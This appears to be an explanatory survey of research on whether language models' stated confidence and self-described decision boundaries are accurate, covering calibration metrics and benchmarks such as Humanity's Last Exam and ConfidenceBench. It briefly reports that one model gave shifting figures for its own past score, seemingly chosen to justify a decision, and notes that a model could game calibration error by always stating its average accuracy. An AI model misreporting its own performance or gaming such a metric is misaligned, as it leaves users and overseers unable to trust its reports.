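# How reliable are AI systems' reports about their own uncertainty and category boundaries?

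## What the reports claim and how they are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who use them often want to know how likely an answer is to be right, or how it would have changed if the case had been slightly different. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model, which will nearly always reply. A reply in which a model makes a statement about itself is called a self-report.

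Some self-reports concern confidence. A model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra, and I am 90% sure". Others concern category boundaries. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that classes a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg as at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and the model replies that it would have done so if the blood pressure were 110. A model also describes a category boundary when it explains which poems it counts as sonnets or which requests it would refuse.

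Both kinds of report matter because people act on them. Someone who reads "90% sure" may not look the answer up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one of them gives low confidence on the answers it gets wrong, only its user knows which answers to double-check, and the accuracy figures don't show this difference.

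### Three things to check a report against

"I am 90% sure" sounds like a single claim, but researchers can hold it up against three different things.

- **The correct answer.** Collect many answers that came with "90% sure" and count how many were right.
- **The model's own behaviour.** Put the question again in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation in which the model cannot see its earlier answer, and see whether the same answer comes back.
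- **The model's internal state.** Record the activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer, and train a probe (a simple classifier) to read signs of uncertainty from them.

The blood-pressure statement is best scored against the model's own behaviour, because "I would have said low risk" is a claim about the model, not the patient's health. The test is to describe the same man with a reading of 110 in a fresh context and check whether the model classifies him as low risk. Mayne and colleagues insist on the fresh context because an earlier prediction left in view can bias the new one. A model could be very bad at cardiology and still describe its own classification boundary exactly. It could also give a medically sensible threshold that its own classifications ignore, and that error would be harder to spot because the statement sounds plausible.

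A statement of confidence can also be accurate by one standard and inaccurate by another. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 19 of 20 fresh contexts and states that it is 95% sure. That is a fair description of its behaviour, but if the answer is a popular misconception, the stated confidence is far too high as an estimate of whether the answer is correct. The confidence can also be checked against the model's internal state, which may not match its behaviour or its accuracy. In their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a maths question put to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A high stated confidence would have matched the behaviour and failed the other two checks. This single example shows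 that the checks can disagree, but not how often they do.

Most research uses only the first check. Of the 159 papers on measuring uncertainty that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 scored their measures against correct answers, and six compared a model's different signals of uncertainty with one another. So when a paper reports that a model's confidence is good, it usually means that the confidence predicts whether the model's answers are correct. A model could make such predictions by learning which topics language models tend to get wrong, without reporting on anything that happened inside it while it answered.

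### Stated confidence, token probability and sample agreement

Papers use "confidence" for several different numbers. One is stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. It is the probability or degree of certainty that a model writes out when asked. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer each four-option question and give a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a blind guess. This method works on any chatbot, including those with closed internals. However, they acknowledge that the number may partly reflect how the model follows the prompt rather than how uncertain it is.

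Token probability requires no statement at all. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network assigns each token a probability given everything before it. For a question $x$ and an answer made of $T$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_T$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{T-1}).$$

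If an answer has three tokens, each with probability 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.73. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which brings this score back to 0.9. It is harder to correct for the fact that the probability applies to one particular wording. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the network divides its probability between them, so each can score low even when the network strongly favors that answer.

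Sample agreement is how often a model gives the same answer, regardless of wording, when asked the same question repeatedly. If 14 of 20 replies give ten cents as the answer, the agreement is 0.7. This requires generating twenty answers instead of one and deciding which replies count as the same.

These numbers are not interchangeable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several of them across 30 experimental conditions. Sample agreement separated more reliable from less reliable answers about twice as well as stated confidence did, but took roughly ten times as much computation. Stated confidence also shifted with the format of the request. Results vary across other comparisons. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities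 estimated by sampling, that Ni and colleagues found token probability better on less common questions, and that Xiong and colleagues favoured sample agreement. It also finds that which signal performs best can depend on how performance is measured, even when the answers stay the same. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds another signal, the verbal hedge ("probably", "almost certainly"), which has to be mapped to a number before it can be scored.

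*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers two hypotheses about what a model does when asked for its confidence. It may read off its token probabilities, or it may separately assess how well the answer fits the question.

### Scoring stated confidence

Stated confidence can be scored on calibration and discrimination, and a model can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be right. Calibration describes a set of answers, so no single answer can be well or badly calibrated. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but has no discrimination.

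Let $p_i$ be the stated probability for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared difference over $N$ answers, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

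$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) looks at discrimination alone. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one came with the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}).$$

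A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the stated numbers are no help in telling right from wrong.

To see how these measures behave, suppose a model gets six of ten answers right, and consider three ways it might have stated its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
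| 90% on the six right, 15% on the four wrong | 0.015 | 0.12 | 1 |

With 90% throughout, each right answer contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the Brier score is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. With 60% throughout, it is $(6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.24$. Calibration is now perfect, but a user still can't tell which four answers to distrust. The mixed statements identify those four, and their Brier score is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.0225)/10 = 0.015$. Their ECE, however, is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.12$, worse than the flat 60%'s ECE of 0, because answers stated at 90% were right every time and answers stated at 15% were never right.

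Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about exactly this weakness: a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its average accuracy every time. The Brier score is harder to game. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The remainder, $q(1-q)$, is what a perfectly calibrated model still pays for not knowing which answers are right. It is 0.24 at 60% accuracy. For blind guessing among four options it is 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use.

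ECE also depends on the bins. If all ten mixed statements go into a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so ECE falls from 0.12 to zero. Small samples also make ECE unreliable. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% six times and 15% four times would get all six 90% statements right and all four 15% statements wrong about 28% of the time, so the 0.12 could easily be luck.

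AUROC depends only on how a model's stated confidences rank its answers. Suppose a model states 90% on every answer it gets right and less on every answer it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and would still be 1 if every stated confidence were divided by ten, so that it stated 9% on its right answers. A paper that reports only AUROC has therefore not measured calibration, and 81 of the 146 correctness papers in Liang and colleagues' survey report only ranking measures like it. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as stated confidence. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.0475 even though its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so Brier scores from an easy test and a hard one are not comparable.

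### Vague words, ambiguous words and misdescribed lines

None of these formulas applies directly to a statement like "I would have said low risk at 110". To score it, researchers first need to use the model's actual classifications to locate its category boundary, the line between the cases it puts in a category and the cases it leaves out, but sometimes there is no such line.

The obvious reason is vagueness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry ties to borderline cases that no amount of further inquiry would settle. A one-day-old human is a child, and one more day never seems to turn a child into a non-child, but repeating that step often enough makes a man of a hundred a child too. This is the sorites paradox, and it arises because nobody can identify the day on which the step fails. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "tall" as having a threshold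 that varies from one judgement to the next, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 178 cm then counts as tall about a third of the time, and a man of 190 cm about 98% of the time. If a model classifies this way, the accurate self-report is "around 180, and I vary near there", while a flat "180" would give the correct average but wrongly imply that the threshold is fixed.

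Ambiguity is a different problem from vagueness. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring or a young person. A model might state that childhood ends at 18 and then, in a fresh context, agree that a woman of forty is her mother's child. It has used two meanings, and its description of each may be accurate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the competing meanings are very similar ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"). For testing self-reports, it is more useful to separate the two, because an experimenter can remove ambiguity by specifying the meaning in the question, but vagueness remains. Many of the words that matter in practice are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even when the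 question specifies emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a given case qualifies.

A model can apply a vague word with a sharp boundary. Suppose a model always chooses its likeliest token and is asked, with one fixed prompt, whether a man is tall at every height from 150 to 210 cm. If it must answer yes or no, its answer will switch somewhere. Philosophers disagree about epistemicism, the view that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody knows. Something like it is true of a model under one fixed prompt, though an experimenter can find the boundary by trying every case. How far the boundary moves when the prompt changes matters more. Mayne and colleagues tested 50 rewordings of an income-prediction prompt on Llama 3.3 70B and found its classifications stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. The cases in that band are the model's borderline cases, where small changes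 in the case or the prompt change the classification. If a model reports a boundary well outside the band, its report is wrong, and vagueness does not excuse the error.

### Privileged access

A self-report can pass all of these tests and still be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outsider with the same text does not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels but everyone else has to infer from what they can observe. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard, which is that the model's way of getting the information must be more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider who can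 rerun the model a thousand times will predict it very well.

Accurate self-prediction is not enough to meet that standard. If nearly every chatbot refuses to write a bomb recipe, a model can correctly predict its own refusal, but so can anyone familiar with chatbots. Song and colleagues give the example of a man whose temperature is taken while he sleeps. If he is shown the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who looked at it. They then ran an equivalent test on four GPT and Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was high or low. The models nearly always answered high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging the temperature from their own sentences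 than other models were.

One way to test a model's self-knowledge is to compare its predictions about itself with an outsider's. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models to predict how often they would show various behaviours, such as dropping a correct answer when a user pushed back. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behaviour (0.24, where 1 is perfect). Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" did about as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35). This result matters most for behaviours on which models differ. On ability tests, models mostly find the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge can add little to a prediction.

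In a stricter version of the comparison, researchers train one model on records of its own behaviour and a second model on the same records about the first. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran this test with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the second model did equally well each time.

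By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were better guides to their later behaviour than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. Some of that advantage may come from written reasoning that the other models never saw, although the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, showed the advantage too. The findings need not conflict, because explaining one answer just given is a narrower task than forecasting behaviour across many situations, and a model might have privileged access in the first case but not the second.

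Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which also requires second-order computation, meaning that the network represents its own states. Someone deciding whether to rely on a stated 90% confidence can use a lower standard. A report that draws only on public knowledge about language models can still be accurate, though a second model could have supplied it.

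## Benchmarks that compare stated confidence with correct answers

Most studies check stated confidence against correct answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of earlier work with Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who introduced two measures. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own proposed answer is true. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they trained the model to estimate from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

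Tian and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence as a number, which neither earlier measure required. They tested models tuned on human feedback, which can distort token probabilities, and found that the stated numbers could be a better guide to correctness than those probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of asking. Stated confidence was systematically too high and changed with the prompt, and no method was best in every case. The overconfidence tended to shrink in more capable models, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note.

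### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on popular tests, which left few errors to study. Humanity's Last Exam, released that January, was meant to be much harder. Its 2,500 expert-level questions cover more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact short answer.

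The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how the exam measures confidence. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and copies out the confidence, entering 100 if there is none. The published figure is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like expected calibration error, it groups answers by stated confidence, but it squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more:

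$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

The five models tested at the benchmark's launch were poorly calibrated. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89 percentage points, and the other four models had calibration errors between 73 and 88 points.

Errors have fallen since then. On the leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated in September 2026, the top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. The second-place model has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, the lowest on the board. In August 2025, the lowest error on the same leaderboard, then at Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 34. The table below shows May 2026 figures for several models, from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, along with some of the earlier figures. The last column shows the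 error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. Its error is only three points lower than it would have been if the model had always stated complete certainty. GPT-5.4 Pro's error is well below the figure in the last column, so it must sometimes have stated less than complete certainty.

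The strongest current models are more accurate still. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions that the exam's organisers launched in September 2026. At that accuracy, a model that claimed to be certain of every answer would have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points.

### Why a very hard test inflates overconfidence

Part of the explanation is that a model with 5% accuracy can be overconfident by up to 95 points on average but underconfident by at most 5. A model that habitually states middling or high confidence will therefore look severely overconfident on this exam, though it may look underconfident on an easy one.

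In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. o3's calibration error was 34 with its own confidence and 36 with random numbers, which was not a significant difference. o1's error was 83 with its own confidence and 45 with random numbers. o3's error was much lower than its predecessors' mostly because it spread its stated confidence across the whole range. When Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence, they saw no strong relationship.

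Their figures also show that the RMS error adds little here to average confidence minus accuracy. That difference is 85 points for o1, 83 for o3-mini, 59 for o4-mini and 35 for o3, while the published errors are 83, 80, 57 and 34. (An RMS error over all the answers can't be smaller than the average gap, so the calculation seems to leave some answers out, though the effect is small.) A model could therefore improve its score a great deal just by stating lower confidence on every answer.

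The way the organisers chose the questions also affects the measured calibration error. They tested each candidate question on several leading models and kept an exact-answer question only if every model failed it, or a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human review. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence, it gets 800 right. If only the 200 it missed are kept, the model has stated 80% confidence on questions it always got wrong, so its calibration error is 80 percentage points, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the full set.

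GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were used to filter the questions, and they had calibration errors of 83 to 89 in the launch results. DeepSeek R1, which was not used as a filter, had the lowest error at launch, 73. That is still very large, but filtering can also raise the error of a model outside the filter if it makes the same mistakes as the models inside it.

Wrong answer keys add to the problem, because a confident correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Selecting questions that models fail also tends to select questions with wrong keys. The organisers' final audit put expert disagreement at 15.4%, and according to Wikipedia the research group FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect. Wrong keys can't explain the launch figures, though. Even if o1 had answered another 15% of the exam correctly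 and been marked wrong, its accuracy would have been 23%, against an average confidence of 93%.

Some real overconfidence therefore remains. Nobody told the models that the exam questions had been chosen to be hard for them, but a question about hummingbird tendons looks hard, and a careful respondent would state lower confidence. Han and colleagues' comparison with GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, shows how much the models lowered theirs. Between GSM8K and the exam, o1's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 8.0%, while its average confidence fell only from 100% to 93%. For o3, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 20.3% and confidence from 84% to 55%, so it was underconfident on the easy test and heavily overconfident on the hard one. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes a 2026 preprint that measured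 it in three OpenAI models. A single figure for models' overconfidence means little without the difficulty of the test.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids some of these problems. The first author wrote all 200 questions by hand, without filtering them against models, and has kept them private so they can't leak into training data. The questions fall into four groups of 50.

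- Spatial reasoning questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom that someone turns upside down onto a table.
- High-precision mathematics questions punish small slips. One asks for the third decimal digit of √867, multiplied by √456 and rounded. The digit is 4 and the result 85, but anyone who first rounds √867 to 29.445 will use 5 and get 107.
- Word lookup questions ask for things like the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
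- "Unknowable" questions concern facts that a model should have no way to know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Each answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than the blind-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Someone who guesses among the four options and says 25% each time is right a quarter of the time, for a penalty of $(0.25-1)^2 = 0.5625$, and wrong three quarters of the time, for a penalty of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$:

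$$\tfrac14 \times 0.5625 + \tfrac34 \times 0.0625 = 0.1406 + 0.0469 = 0.1875.$$

Blind guessing is an odd baseline for a model that knows many of the answers, so "worse than guessing" is less damning than it sounds. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67.3% of the time. Had it stated 67.3% confidence on every question, its calibration would have been perfect, but its Brier score would have been $0.673 \times 0.327 = 0.220$, still worse than the blind guesser's. The guesser scores well because its answers are predictably wrong most of the time. It is fairer to compare each model with the score it would have got by always stating its own overall accuracy.

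| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
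| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

By this standard, only Flash-Lite did much worse than stating the same confidence every time. Nearly all its stated confidence levels were either around 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy barely rose with its confidence.

The paper's main claim is that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most accurate model but Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated. The Brier scores don't support the claim about calibration. Both models score 0.103, Opus leads only on the unrounded figures, and the scores varied between runs by 0.006 for Opus and 0.012 for Gemini. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is the wrong measure for this claim. ECE is a better one, and Opus leads Gemini on it by 0.069 to 0.086, but that gap is smaller than Gemini's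 run-to-run variation of 0.019, and GPT-5 Standard is marginally ahead of both. In Opus's favour, its stated confidence cut its Brier score by 44% compared with the flat statement, while Gemini's cut it by 28%.

Evidence of progress is firmer within one model family. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, ECE halved from 0.141 to 0.069 and the Brier score fell from 0.149 to 0.103, improvements that the small rise in accuracy, from 74.5% to 76.0%, can't explain. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

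ffrench-Constant and colleagues also suggest that frontier models can match or exceed the human baseline. That baseline is one volunteer, who took the test once with internet access and a minute per question. A difference between 0.103 and 0.105 says nothing about people in general. The volunteer's reported scores for the four groups (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) also average 66%, not the 70.5% given as the overall accuracy, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

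Refusals are a smaller source of uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and most refusals across the models were on word lookup, often for copyright reasons. The stated method is to score each refusal as a random answer at 25%, but the counts in the results table exclude refusals, so the scores may too. If so, including them would raise Nano's score from 0.133 to about 0.143.

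On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but chose the right option far more than a quarter of the time, so they were underconfident. The paper treats this as the safer kind of error, and for most users it is. But it also means that the questions were not quite unknowable. Some colours are likelier than others for a Madrid kiosk, and a person inventing three wrong options may leave clues. The models used such information to choose their answers but not to set their stated confidence. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it defined 25 as guessing randomly among four options. A model that recognised the type of question could have copied the number from the instructions.

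### Short trivia questions, without special training

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on an easier task. On 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset, they compared three signals that require no extra training or access to the model's internals. The first was the confidence the model stated with its answer. For the second, they showed the model its answer in a separate call and asked for the probability that it was true, a written version of Kadavath's P(True). The third was the agreement between the model's answer and three more answers it gave to the same question.

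| | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well and was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet. Asking afterwards worked slightly better for Sonnet but made DeepSeek underconfident, with an average P(True) of 78% and an accuracy of 91%. Agreement between the original answer and three extra answers came last, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement could also take only four values, which left many ties, and a larger sample might have done better. Averaging agreement and stated confidence brought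 no reliable gain.

Nine and eight errors are very small samples. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors has a weight of one ninth in its AUROC, so one confident mistake could lower the score by up to 0.11. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have ranked the signals precisely.

The most useful lesson may be that grading errors can distort measures of calibration. Automatic matching first marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. Meyer and colleagues read these answers and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly said eight. The researchers also dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. These changes removed about a third of the apparent errors, and the models' calibration looked much better afterwards.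 However, the researchers did not check the answers marked right, so some of those may be wrong.

Results for longer text were less reassuring. DeepSeek wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. Its average confidence was 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and one of them had a confidence of at least 90%. A reader who checked only the claims below 80% could easily miss false ones.

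### Judging the question instead of the answerer

It can be possible to score well on any of these tests just by knowing which questions tend to be hard. Suppose half the questions in a test look easy and half look hard, and models get 95% of the easy-looking ones and 30% of the hard-looking ones right. An outsider who has never seen a given model's answers could state 95% confidence for every easy-looking question and 30% for every hard-looking one. Those statements would be perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score would be 0.129, better than the 0.234 from stating the overall accuracy each time, and their AUROC would be about 0.85.

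A model could do the same, since a question's wording shows whether it concerns a capital city or an obscure boxer. ConfidenceBench makes this particularly easy because its four groups of questions look so different. For example, the wording of a question about yesterday's kiosk makes it clear that the answer will be a guess. When o3 stated lower confidence on Humanity's Last Exam than on simple maths, it may also have responded to how the questions looked.

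Confidence estimates based on how hard a question looks are unreliable when its appearance is misleading. The marble puzzle looks easy enough for a child, and Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial questions like it. We would expect this if the model judged difficulty by appearance, but a model could also fail this way by consulting its own state and misreading it. Exam questions are less often misleading in this way than everyday requests to chatbots.

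Comparing the model's stated confidence with an outsider's predictions of its errors would help separate the two explanations. So would testing whether stated confidence still picks out the wrong answers among questions that look equally hard. Neither ConfidenceBench nor Meyer and colleagues' study included such a comparison. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) come closest in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, where they trained ten models to predict their own accuracy before answering. On subjects not covered in training, the models' confidence tracked how consistently they answered rather than how often they were right. Consistency depends partly on the model, but it is hard to separate from how easy a question looks, since a question that looks easy will often get the same answer every time.

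## Tests against the model's own choices and repeated answers

Because monkeys can't say how sure they are, psychologists give them memory or perception tasks of varying difficulty and let them skip some. If a monkey mostly skips the ones it would have failed, they infer that it is acting on its uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a version for rodents. The animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right according to which is stronger. It can then wait for a delayed reward or leave and start a new trial, and researchers treat leaving as a sign of doubt.

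Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that asking a language model directly about itself yields poor evidence. Models learn from human writing, including people's accounts of their own minds, and can produce a convincing account from that alone. Ackerman therefore adapted the animal method into two games in which a model does better if it can use information about itself. Tests of choices check whether a stated 60% has any connection with what the model does next, which accuracy benchmarks can't show.

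### The Delegate Game

Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. Each model first answered hard science questions and obscure factual questions alone, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. It then played a game with an invented teammate. The model saw 50 earlier questions with its own ungraded answers and whether the teammate had answered each one correctly. For each new question, it could answer or pass the question to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. A model that can use its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong when working alone.

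A model might also pass on questions that merely look hard. To control for this, Ackerman recorded each question's subject, length, answer type, share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, human difficulty ratings. When a model's token probabilities were available, the controls also included its estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing what the controls can predict.

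Even after controls, many models were more likely to pass on questions they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation between answering a question correctly alone and choosing to answer it in the game was about 0.3, and few models showed an effect on all four question sets. Newer and more capable models tended to do better, a trend that was statistically significant on three of the four sets.

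This measure is harsh, because a model that is confidently wrong has no reason to pass. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with the model's token probabilities when it answered alone. On a multiple-choice question, the spread of these probabilities over the options can be summarised as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and highest when all the options are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to answer or pass reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so the choices matched the models' uncertainty better than they matched the models' mistakes.

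On multiple-choice questions, a model may pass for a simpler reason. It replies with either an answer letter or the letter for passing, and it may choose the letter for passing only because no answer letter has a high probability. Ackerman ran a version in which the model first said only whether it would answer, then saw the question again. The effect shrank, but most of the models tested still showed it.

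Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. For most models, stated confidence followed surface signs of difficulty more closely than the game choices did, and token probabilities less closely. This supports studying what models do, although their choices also depended heavily on surface signs, which they often misread. Several models chose to pass more often on factual questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those questions.

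Some models were also reluctant to pass, even to a teammate with a perfect record. The four OpenAI models nearly always leaned towards answering, GPT-5 most of all, while Grok 3 leaned towards passing. Ackerman suspects that training on human feedback plays a part. Reluctance to pass can keep the correlation low even when a model passes on the right questions. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right alone and passes on only ten. Even if all ten are questions it got wrong, the ordinary correlation between being right and choosing to answer is only 0.27. A low correlation can therefore mean that a model has little sense of its own uncertainty, or that it has a good one and rarely acts on it.

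The models could also have played better with the information they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. The reasons models gave for their choices weren't much help either. Claude Opus 4.1, which had never seen its own results, put its score on the first 50 questions at 22%, 36% and 64% on different occasions, and seemed to pick whichever figure suited its decision.

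### The Second Chance Game

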